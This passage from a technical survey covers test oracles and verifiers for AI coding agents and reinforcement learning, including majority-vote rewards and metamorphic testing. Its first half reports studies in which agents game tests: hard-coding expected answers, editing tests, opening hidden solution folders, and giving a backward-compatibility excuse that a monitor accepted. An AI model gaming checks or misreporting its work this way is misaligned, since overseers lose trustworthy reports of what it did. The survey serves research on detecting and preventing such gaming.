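- *Instructions.* On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 took a shortcut more than 85% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time with the strictest ones. For o3, the strictest instructions still left a rate of 33%.
- *A way out.* When GPT-5 could end a conflicting SWE-bench task by asking for human help, its rate fell from 54% to 9%. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.
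- *Access to the tests.* Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented edits, but it left the other shortcuts open.

These rates come from tasks that models cannot pass honestly, so they do not measure how often the same models take shortcuts on ordinary tasks.

Language model monitors that read records of the agents' work caught 86–89% of the shortcuts on the LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case that a monitor missed, the task was to stop using outdated option names, and the altered test expected the outdated option to take priority. The agent wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted that explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made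 up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

#### Comparing ways to detect a shortcut

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) covers 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, most of them solvable. Agents could read, edit and run the visible tests, but did not know that the researchers had held others back. Gabor and colleagues distinguished hard-coded answers from "heuristic" solutions, which work only on some kinds of input. One heuristic solution handled small cases correctly and returned 0 for all large ones.

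| Agent | Hard-coded answers, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

The ambiguous problems had tests that rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. One could be solved with any pair of numbers that had a certain property. Every pair (n, 1) with n a positive integer had it, but the test accepted only (20250126, 1). No agent could work out that number from the problem, so hard-coding it was almost the only way to pass. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the results suggest that false rejections can encourage gaming.

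Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to detect shortcuts, each based on different evidence:

- *Held-out tests* observe the program's output on inputs that the agent has not seen. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristic solutions, but the other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed the held-out tests as well.
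- *Edit detection* observes whether the test files have changed. It found one edit and five deletions, all by Gemini. Gemini's solutions were correct in all six cases, and it deleted the files only after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up.
- *A language-model judge* reads the problem and the submitted code. On the clear problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. On the ambiguous ones it made two errors of each kind. It could not see the tests, so code written to match a wrong test could look like an honest mistake.

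People reviewed the cases that at least one of these methods had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so the counts could omit shortcuts that escaped all three methods. The judge did much better here than the monitors on SWE-bench tasks, probably because short contest programs are easier to read than changes to a large project.

#### Planted shortcuts

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid the need for a judge by planting the shortcuts themselves. They added a simulated file system to a set of text games and hid shortcuts in it, such as a file with the solution or game code with an exploitable bug. The game's reward stays the same, and a separate program records whenever the agent uses a shortcut. Twelve models used them in an average of 17.2% of trials, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

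Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 command-line tasks by putting the reference solution and the tests in a folder that the agent could open. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. The rate fell to 15.9% when the prompt told it to avoid any unintended way of solving the task, and to zero when the prompt specifically ruled out files with solutions or tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with the general warning, and it was still 16.3% with an explicit ban on reading the folder.

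The paper calls its detector "sound but not complete", because every alert records a real access but an agent can cheat in ways the detector does not monitor. In Howden's terms, it is a necessity oracle for honest work, since an alert shows that the work is invalid but the absence of one leaves its validity unknown. The paper therefore treats its rates as a lower bound on reward hacking.

This is convincing only if opening the files always counts as hacking. According to the paper, a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text the paper reproduces only explains what the files are for. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them, so it is debatable whether this was gaming.

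The same paper tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two open-weight models on the older benchmarks. All four took shortcuts on 78–100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks and on at most 2% of the *EvilGenie* tasks. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four on the command-line tasks but the lowest on *ImpossibleBench*. A model's rate of gaming in one setting evidently does not carry over to another.

Results also differ on task difficulty. Both hack-verifiable studies found more shortcuts on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more on the impossible versions of easier tasks in *ImpossibleBench*. A likely explanation is that harder tasks normally make shortcuts more attractive because honest success is rarer. In *ImpossibleBench* honest success is already impossible, so a harder task may only make a working shortcut harder to find.

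### Is interfering with the checker a form of incompleteness?

Some of these shortcuts satisfy a check as it stands, while others change the check or its inputs. One view is that both exploit a missing requirement. The reward comes from the whole harness, including its files and its report, so a harness that does not check whether the tests have been changed is missing the requirement to keep them intact, much as the record-deletion validator was missing the requirement to keep other records. Checking the files for edits adds that requirement.

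The other view is that interference is a separate failure. An incomplete check correctly applies a rule to real observations, but the rule is too weak. Interference replaces the rule or falsifies the observations, so a stronger rule does not help. For example, even if a merge verifier checks both order and contents, a program that can rewrite the verifier's report can return an empty list and still get full reward. The designer instead has to put the verifier out of the program's reach. A co-author of *Specification gaming* similarly distinguished design from tampering.

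To tell the two apart, an evaluator can rerun the original check on the finished work somewhere the program cannot alter the check. If the work now fails, it passed earlier because the program interfered with the check. If wrong work still passes, the check is too weak. Zhong and colleagues did something similar in their read-only condition, where they restored any edited tests before scoring.

Some cases are still hard to classify. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini edited the test script to remove its time limit, but its solution was correct and passed the original script too. Gabor and colleagues counted this as reward hacking, although the verifier had not accepted a wrong answer. In *ImpossibleBench*, some programs returned values whose own comparison rule made them equal to whatever the test expected. Rerunning the original tests would not catch this, because the files are intact and the program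 supplies part of the comparison. This is interference if the checker includes the operations the test files rely on, but not if it consists only of the files.

Editing a test is not always wrong either. Gabor and colleagues point out that in ordinary software development, the user may want a mistaken test corrected. A reviewer judging such an edit would need to know whether the agent had permission to make it and whether the old test was wrong, and a pass signal contains neither fact.

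## Oracles derived from other programs, earlier versions and majority votes

To decide whether a test is wrong, a reviewer has to compare it with something else. For a test that merges [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], that could be a written description of merging, a second merge program, or the output of last month's version. Mughal and Bilal call this the oracle's source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend a verdict, and distinguish it from the mechanism that computes the verdict. The term "LLM-as-a-judge", for example, describes only a mechanism, because the judge may be applying a written specification, a person's criteria, or whatever the model learned in training.

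Of the 83 studies reviewed, 35 relied mainly on a description of the intended behaviour, 17 on the existing code or its tests, 17 on the model's own knowledge and 7 on a person's criteria. Only 5 relied mainly on a separate implementation and 2 on an earlier version. Just over half of the oracles used no specification. Such oracles can work where nobody has written a specification, but they inherit the errors of whatever they use instead.

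| Oracle | What it compares the output with | Use with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-oracle | the output of a second, independently written program | reference answers and reference solutions |
| N-version oracle | the most common output of several programs | rewards for matching the model's most common answer |
| Regression oracle | the behaviour of an earlier version | regression tests in benchmarks such as SWE-bench |
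| Mined invariants | patterns in recorded runs | assertions that a model writes from existing code |

### Comparing independently written programs

Davis and Weyuker introduced the pseudo-oracle for programs whose right output nobody knows in advance. A second team writes another program for the same task, perhaps in a different language, and the tester compares the two. Barr and colleagues state the condition formally. If programs $f_1$ and $f_2$ return $o_1$ and $o_2$ on the same input, the pseudo-oracle accepts when

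$$f_1 \neq f_2 \quad \text{and} \quad o_1 = o_2.$$

An N-version oracle extends this to $k$ programs, all different from one another. If $m(o)$ is the number of programs that return the output $o$, the oracle accepts when

$$\max_o m(o) \geq t$$

for some threshold $t$. Setting $t = k$ requires all the programs to agree. For a majority, Barr and colleagues set $t$ to $k/2$, rounded up. With an even number of programs this also accepts a tie, such as two against two, so a strict majority needs a slightly higher threshold.

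A pseudo-oracle accepts two programs' outputs when they agree, even if both are wrong. Suppose two merge programs both stop when one list runs out. Given [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], both return [1, 2, 3, 3], which is missing the 5, and the pseudo-oracle accepts. If only one program has this fault, the outputs differ, and the tester learns that at least one program is wrong but not which. A majority vote with a third program can identify the faulty one, unless the third program shares the fault.

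The formal condition for these oracles requires only that the programs differ, which does not make their errors independent. The usual argument for the oracles is that independently written programs fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would both fail on only one in a million, and the oracle would miss the error only if both returned the same wrong output.

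An answer key for mathematics problems serves as the second program, since its answers were worked out separately. If an entry in the key is wrong, the verifier rejects correct answers and accepts any that contain the same mistake. Such errors are more likely to matter when a language model wrote the key and the model in training tends to make the same mistakes.

### Testing the independence assumption

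*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random tests and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

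The 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence.

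One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from the University of California failed on all of them, although fewer than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. Another Virginia program failed on 71 tests, and two California programs also failed on all 71. A majority vote among those three programs could not have produced a fully correct output on any of those 71 tests.

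Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing catches one-off mistakes more easily than common ones.

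The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they concluded only that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless. The size of the shortfall depends on the software. Testers who compare C compilers rarely find two that produce the same wrong result, probably because most of the bugs are deep inside optimisers that have little in common.

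### Earlier versions and recorded runs

Testers who use a regression oracle assume that the previous version of a program handles existing features correctly. Barr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. If a change only corrects faults, the tester can reuse the old version's oracle, $D_i$. If it adds features, the tester adds new checks, $\Delta D$, and keeps the old ones. If the requirements have changed, the new checks must replace the old ones wherever the two disagree.

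Benchmarks such as SWE-bench mostly follow the pattern for added features, with tests of the requested change as the new checks and regression tests as the old ones. Audits have found gaps in both. A regression oracle can also preserve old faults. For example, if the old merge program stops when one list runs out and a tool records its outputs as the expected results, the expected result in the recorded test is [1, 2, 3, 3]. Later versions with the same fault then pass the test, and a correct repair fails it.

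Testers can also derive general rules from recorded runs. Daikon, a tool for this, starts with a large set $I$ of possible invariants, such as "the output is sorted" or "the output is as long as the two inputs together". It runs the program and discards every candidate that some run violates. After runs $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the remaining set is

$$I_n = \{x \in I : \text{every run } r_1, \dots, r_n \text{ satisfies } x\},$$

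and later runs must satisfy everything in it. If the faulty merge program supplies the runs, Daikon discards the length rule, although the rule is true of correct merges. If the program is correct but every run merges three elements with two, Daikon may keep the rule that the output has five elements, and would then reject correct merges of longer lists.

Human review does not reliably remove incorrect invariants. Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misclassified half of the incorrect invariants that Daikon had inferred.

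### Tests that language models write

CodeT chooses among candidate programs by ranking them on how well they agree with generated tests. This can favour a program that misreads the specification in the same way as the tests. If a model takes "merge" to include removing duplicates, its tests will expect [1, 2, 3, 5], and a program that also removes duplicates will rank above a correct one. Sion and April (2026) observe in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that code and tests that come from one interpretation of a specification can be "mutually consistent and jointly wrong".

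They also cite TOGLL, a study of oracles written by language models, for the point that an oracle's correctness and strength need separate measurements. The assertion that a merged list is sorted is correct but weak, since a list of zeros passes. The assertion that the list contains no repeated elements rejects the zeros but is wrong, because it also rejects valid merged lists such as [1, 2, 3, 3, 5].

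Mughal and Bilal rank references by how independent they are, with a separately developed implementation first, a comparison among existing implementations second, and a consensus among programs that the same model wrote last. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), cost was a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program, and people have begun to experiment with the idea again now that language models have reduced that cost. But versions from one model share its training, which is a reason to expect them to fail together more often than the students' programs did.

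Sion and April tested whether a separate verifier finds more faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote programs for three small services, along with its own tests. Either the same model in a fresh context or GPT-5.5 then wrote further tests from the specification and the code. Sion and April ran each set of tests on versions of the services containing a total of 46 planted faults. On average, the original tests detected 85.1% of the faults, the tests from the fresh Claude context 95.4%, and those from GPT-5.5 85.1%.

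Using another company's model therefore did not help in this experiment, but one pair of models is not enough to separate the effect of independence from that of skill at writing tests. All the programs Claude wrote were also correct, so the experiment measured how many cases the tests left out and could not show how often a model makes the same error in its code and its tests.

Up to 2.3% of the extra tests failed on the reference implementation because they required something incorrect or unspecified. Even after Sion and April fixed a fault in their own test software, the full set of tests from the fresh Claude context blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

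### Majority votes as rewards

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on questions without an answer key. The model samples several answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 if not. This is an N-version oracle whose versions are samples from a single model. A few lines of code compute the reward exactly, but the answer that counts as correct can change during training.

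Suppose a model is rewarded for matching the majority answer to a question. The right answer is 15, but the model answers 12 five times and 15 three times. Under the GRPO formula, each wrong answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each right one about −1.29, so the update makes 12 more probable. Once all eight answers are 12, the average reward is 1 and the accuracy is 0. Every advantage is then zero, so the question provides no training signal to correct the error. If 15 had won the first vote, the same rule would have trained the model towards the right answer.

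Sampling more answers makes a majority vote more reliable only if the right answer is the model's most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the case where the most common answer is wrong from the case where a small sample happens to give a misleading majority. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is right 60% of the time has a wrong majority in about 27% of samples of nine and about 2% of samples of 101. If it is right only 40% of the time, those figures are about 73% and 98%.

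*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the most common answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. When two answers are nearly tied, chance can decide which one wins. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that sampling noise decides these near-ties early. Once the models had settled on an answer, they did not switch on any of the 1,792 questions that stayed in training.

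#### Agreement rises while accuracy collapses

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model a long training run on about 17,400 problems, with 32 sampled answers per problem. At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as in training with the correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the majority reward jumped. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

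Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for matching the majority vote can earn the highest possible reward by giving the same answer to every question. Answering every question correctly earns the same reward but is much harder to learn. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model trained on majority votes that works through a problem correctly and then answers 0 to match the consensus.

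Short runs usually avoid this collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that, on two other sets of training problems, training on majority votes matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers. They suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training. *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 percentage points across 42 model-benchmark combinations.

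One proposed explanation for these successes, described by Hwang and colleagues, is that inconsistent errors on different questions cancel out when the model learns from many questions at once. This is another form of the independence assumption, since errors that all push the model towards the same fixed answer do not cancel.

#### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at many individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the MATH-500 benchmark, its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, but they classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. On the problems that degraded or that the model never solved, the right answer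 won about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third.

A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, degraded on only 0.8% of the same problems. Lin and colleagues call the accuracy gains "largely an illusion of learning", because most came from problems the models could already sometimes solve. This seems too harsh, since a model is more useful once it solves such problems reliably. But the method is least dependable on hard problems, where a designer is also least likely to have an answer key. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

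### A reference compared with itself

Even a correct reference solution leads to wrong verdicts if the software compares it with the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such a fault while auditing τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle retail and airline requests by changing a database. The oracle records the state of the agent's database, resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it and compares the two states, but never restores the agent's version.

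The first verdict is correct, and τ-bench's own software uses only that one. But Chen's software scored each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result. The oracle was comparing the reference with itself, which violates the condition $f_1 \neq f_2$ for a pseudo-oracle. As a result, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

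To correct the scores, Chen took the recorded actions from 4,320 runs and repeated them on clean databases. All 33,402 responses from the agents' tools matched the originals, which is good evidence that the replay was faithful. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

Correcting the scoring lowered the four agents' scores by 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points and changed their ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place, with 98.0%, to third. Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest corrected score, 73.1%, but its lead over the next agent was within the margin of error. No agent had exploited the fault, but in training, the same scoring would have rewarded agents for leaving the database untouched.

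Chen's audit treats the oracle as a program that needs tests of its own. Five of its eight checks concern the state of the environment:

- Calling the oracle must not change the state that it grades.
- Two calls in a row must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which the software scores the runs must not matter.
- If the oracle fails partway through, it must restore the state and report the error.
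- When a session ends, the environment must still be as the agent left it.

The other three checks use known answers. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail, while the reference solution and an accepted alternative spelling of a required output must both pass.

To test these checks, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the oracles for the two τ-bench domains and one artificial domain. The checks caught 54 of the 57 defective oracles whose behaviour differed detectably from a working oracle's, and raised no false alarm on the repaired oracle. In all three misses, the oracle hid its internal errors, so the relevant check reported "not applicable" instead of a failure. Because Chen designed both the checks and the defects, the detection rate may be lower for unanticipated faults.

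Mughal and Bilal found that studies most often judge a model-based oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, and less often by whether it catches planted faults. An oracle can score well on resemblance by reproducing the known oracle's mistakes.

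## Metamorphic relations between several runs

A tester who has no reference solution or earlier version can still check a program by comparing its outputs with each other. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed running a program on several related inputs and checking whether the outputs are related as they should be. Testers now call the required connection between the runs a metamorphic relation. Unlike a pseudo-oracle, this method doesn't need a second program.

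One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network of two-way roads:

1. *Source test.* The tester asks for the shortest path from c to a. The program returns the path c–d–b–a, with a length of 34. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists.
2. *Follow-up test.* The tester swaps the two ends and asks for the shortest path from a to c.
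3. *Relation.* Because every road works in both directions, the two lengths must be equal.
4. *Verdict.* If the lengths differ, at least one of them is wrong. If both are 34, they may both be right or both be wrong.

The tester does not need to know the correct length. In Howden's terms, the relation is a necessity oracle, which can return "invalid" or "unknown" but never "valid".

Chen and colleagues wanted to use tests that had already passed to find more errors. Suppose a program searches the sorted list [4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40] for 25 and correctly returns position 6. The tester can then search for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which should be at positions 5 and 7. A program that skips an element whenever it moves to the right half of the list finds 25 but reports that both neighbours are missing.

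### How much a relation pins down

The survey by Barr and colleagues illustrates metamorphic relations with the exponential function $e^x$. If a program $p$ computes it correctly, then for every input $a$

$$p(a)\,p(-a) = 1.$$

This relation catches some mistakes. For example, a program might approximate $e^x$ by the first three terms of its series, $1 + x + x^2/2$. It returns 1.345 for 0.3 and 0.745 for −0.3, and their product is about 1.002 instead of 1. The tester can detect the mistake without looking up either value if the check allows a rounding error of less than 0.002.

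But $b^x$ passes for every positive number $b$, because $b^a \times b^{-a} = b^0 = 1$. A program that computes $2^x$ by mistake returns about 1.231 for $x = 0.3$ and 0.812 for $x = -0.3$, and their product is 1. A program that returns 1 for every input also passes, since this is the case $b = 1$. Functions of other forms, such as $e^{x^3}$, pass too.

A second relation is

$$p(a + c) = p(a)\,p(c).$$

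This rules out $e^{x^3}$, which gives $e^8$ for an input of 2, while the product of two runs on 1 is $e \times e = e^2$. It still allows $b^x$ for every positive $b$, including the constant function 1. It also makes the first relation redundant for any program that does not return zero everywhere.

Adding the requirement $p(1) = e$ leaves only one base. Then $p(2) = e^2$, $p(\tfrac12) = \sqrt{e}$, and $p(x) = e^x$ for every fraction $x$. If $p$ is also continuous, it must equal $e^x$ for every real number. Without continuity, some functions satisfy all three requirements but differ from $e^x$ at some irrational inputs.

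For an actual program, the more important assumption is that the relations hold for all inputs, because a tester can check only some inputs, and only up to rounding. The requirement that singled out the right function, $p(1) = e$, is an ordinary test with a known answer, not a metamorphic relation.

Similarly, swapping the two lists in a merge should not change the result, so merge(f, g) = merge(g, f). The program that returns only zeros passes this test, and so does the program that stops when one list runs out. Given [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5] in either order, the first returns five zeros and the second returns [1, 2, 3, 3].

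A better relation is that if the tester adds a number at least as large as every number in both lists to the end of either one, the merged list should gain that number at its end and otherwise stay the same. Both faulty programs fail this test when the tester adds 9 to [1, 3, 3]. The first returns six zeros instead of five zeros and a 9, and the second returns [1, 2, 3, 3, 5] instead of [1, 2, 3, 3, 9].

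This relation determines merging completely when combined with one known answer, that two empty lists merge into an empty list. Any two sorted lists of numbers can be built from empty lists in this way, starting with the smallest number. For [1, 3, 3] and [2, 5], six runs are enough to prove that the program's answer is right. The choice of relation matters much more than the number of runs, because swapping the lists would never expose the zeros, even in a million runs.

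### When the program uses the relation itself

Weyuker's 1982 paper on non-testable programs warns about such checks. If a program uses an identity to compute the cosine from the sine, checking the same identity cannot show whether the sine is right. Suppose the identity is $\sin^2 x + \cos^2 x = 1$ and the program returns 0.6 for the sine of 42°, when the true value is about 0.669. It then computes the cosine as $\sqrt{1 - 0.36} = 0.8$. The two squares add up to 1, so the check passes even though both values are wrong.

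A human programmer may use an identity for convenience, but rewarding an optimiser for satisfying a relation encourages that use. A model can easily satisfy a relation without solving the task in two ways. If it sees both inputs, it can answer the first arbitrarily and derive the second answer from the first. It can also ignore the input, since a constant answer satisfies every relation that requires the answer to stay the same. Giving the two inputs to separate copies of the model prevents the first shortcut but not the second. To rule out constant answers, a designer needs relations that require the output to change, or some questions with known answers.

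### Renaming the trains

In the train experiment by Helff and colleagues, language models had to find a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. The experiment used a metamorphic relation that is harder to satisfy in these ways. Each model's answer is a small program in a logic language. The label check runs this program on the original trains. The renaming check, called isomorphic perturbation testing, runs it again with new names for every train and car but the same colours and other attributes.

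The model writes only one answer and controls neither run, so it cannot adjust the second result to fit the first. A constant answer also fails because the original labels are known and include both directions.

Renaming also exposed shortcuts that looked more like rules than plain lists of names. For example, some defined an eastbound train as one that has any of a list of individually named cars.

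The benchmark has 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The results below are from the 250 hardest tasks, for models that had produced shortcuts and two closely related models that had not.

| Model | Rule survives renaming | Shortcut | Total that pass the label check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
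| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked far above GPT-5 on the label check alone, although it found hardly any working rules. It also produced nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts in the study, so the overall count is weak evidence of how a typical model behaves.

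Two of the OLMo models produced no shortcuts despite RLVR training. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained the same way as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, produced 13 in 1,000 tasks. This fits the view that longer training against a verifier teaches shortcuts, though 13 is a small number. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Their controlled comparison of two verifiers, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, is better evidence about the cause. In the run with the label check, the two scores began to diverge around step 250 of 500, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale.

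A rule can pass the renaming test and still be of little use for classifying new trains. For example, it could describe each eastbound train in full, car by car, instead of naming it. Such a rule would pass as long as no westbound train fitted one of the descriptions.

### A reward for recognising what changed

*NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) used metamorphic relations more directly as a reward. Its tasks are small sets of rules about what someone may do. In one, apprentices may not enter an archive, but anyone on an emergency rescue may, and the second rule has priority, so an apprentice on a rescue may enter. Removing the priority leaves the conflict unresolved, removing the emergency makes entry forbidden, and adding an irrelevant fact should change nothing.

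A model sees an original and an edited version and has to report what changed. It names one of four kinds of edit: a reordering, an irrelevant addition, a change to a supporting fact or a change of priority. It also lists the changes in the verdict, in the rules and facts that support it, and in the status of the arguments and the conflicts between them. Zhang compared three rewards:

- The *answer-only* reward depends on the reported change in the verdict, plus some credit for the right format.
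- The *exact-record* reward mainly requires the whole report to be right.
- The *metamorphic* reward gives partial credit for each part. It also gives credit for reporting no changes when the edit should have had no effect, and for reporting some when it should have had one.

A program called a solver works out the correct report for every pair, so this is not metamorphic testing in the strict sense. The relations determine how to divide the credit, but they do not replace a known answer.

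Zhang trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for 40 steps with each reward and repeated this three times. The average results on 240 test pairs were:

| Correctly reported | Exact-record reward | Answer-only reward | Metamorphic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of edit | 60.8% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Whether the edit was of a kind that changes anything | 79.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% |
| Change in the verdict | 61.0% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
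| Change in support | 56.2% | 59.7% | 62.1% |
| All changes | 43.1% | 43.5% | 44.3% |

The answer-only reward improved the part it measured but made the model worse at recognising edits that change nothing. The model had learned to report a change more often, which helps when the verdict did change. The metamorphic reward achieved the same improvement without most of this decline. However, it produced fully correct lists of changes only about one percentage point more often, or in two to three more pairs out of 240.

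Partial credit also let the model learn from more of the sampled responses. With the exact-record reward, every response received the same reward in about 44% of the groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. The metamorphic reward reduced that share to about 11%.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seems to have learned a version of the same shortcut when trained with the metamorphic reward, even though that reward gave credit for recognising unchanged pairs. All three versions of this model started from one that Zhang had already trained with the exact-record reward. After further training, the metamorphic version named the kind of edit correctly for 33.8% of the pairs, compared with 24.2% for the exact-record version and 22.1% for the answer-only version. Random guessing would give 25%. All 81 of the metamorphic version's correct labels were for edits that changed something, and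 it got none of the 120 other pairs right. On rule structures that had not appeared in training, it named the edit correctly for 25.8% of the pairs, no better than the exact-record version.

### Choosing relations for language models

Metamorphic testing is attractive for language models because one relation can check any number of unlabelled texts. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 relations from earlier work. A typical one is that paraphrasing a text should not change the model's answer to a question about it. The paper applies 36 of them to GPT-4 and two other models in about 561,000 tests.

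On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, but the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. A relation with a high rate is not necessarily good at finding faults, because some violations are false alarms. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged only 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, reports false alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

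The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. For example, an automatic misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model can reasonably answer differently. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. When a question has several right answers, a model may give a different one each time, and a low similarity score between them may count as a contradiction.

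Cho and colleagues used datasets with known answers, so one can calculate how informative a pass was. According to the datasets, about 37% of the answers to the original questions were wrong overall, compared with about 34% among tests that passed and about 48% among tests that failed. A pass is therefore very weak evidence that the original answer is right. A model that misunderstands a text will often misunderstand its paraphrase in the same way.

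Testers also have to decide which relations justify running a model several times. Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, used search algorithms to find groups of relations that exposed many failures with little text to process. Counting failures alone would favour edits that make a text unreadable, so they multiplied each relation's failure rate by a measure of how similar the edited text was to the original. In their example, a heavy edit with a failure rate of 0.68 and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07, while a lighter one with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 scores 0.29. Substituting synonyms that fit the context and changing the visual form of characters were especially effective across tasks.

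Failure counts do not measure how thoroughly a set of relations tests a program. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a criterion with two parts. The source inputs must satisfy an ordinary standard of thoroughness, such as running every line of the program, and the tester must combine each source input with at least $k$ relations that require different kinds of connection between the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, test sets that met the criterion more fully usually found more faults.

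The examples above suggest why variety matters. Paraphrasing, changing the case of letters and adding an irrelevant sentence all require the answer to stay the same, so a model that always gives the same answer passes all three. It would fail a relation that requires the answer to change, such as adding a negation. But relations that look different can still overlap. For a program that computes the exponential function and returns nonzero values, $p(a)\,p(-a) = 1$ follows in principle from $p(a+c) = p(a)\,p(c)$.

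*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), a short overview for practitioners, recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system and tracking the failure rate over time. Tracking the rate is a sensible way to cope with false alarms because, if the relations and inputs stay the same, a sudden rise in violations after an update deserves attention even when many individual alarms are false.

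### Relations in training and in evaluation

False alarms do more damage in training than in evaluation, where a person can dismiss them, because a training loop turns them directly into a lower reward. Cho and colleagues suggest that some false alarms matter less in an automated pipeline, such as fine-tuning. This would be true if they were random, but when the team reran the failing tests, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad edit occurred in all ten runs. A model trained on such a relation would receive the same wrong signal repeatedly.

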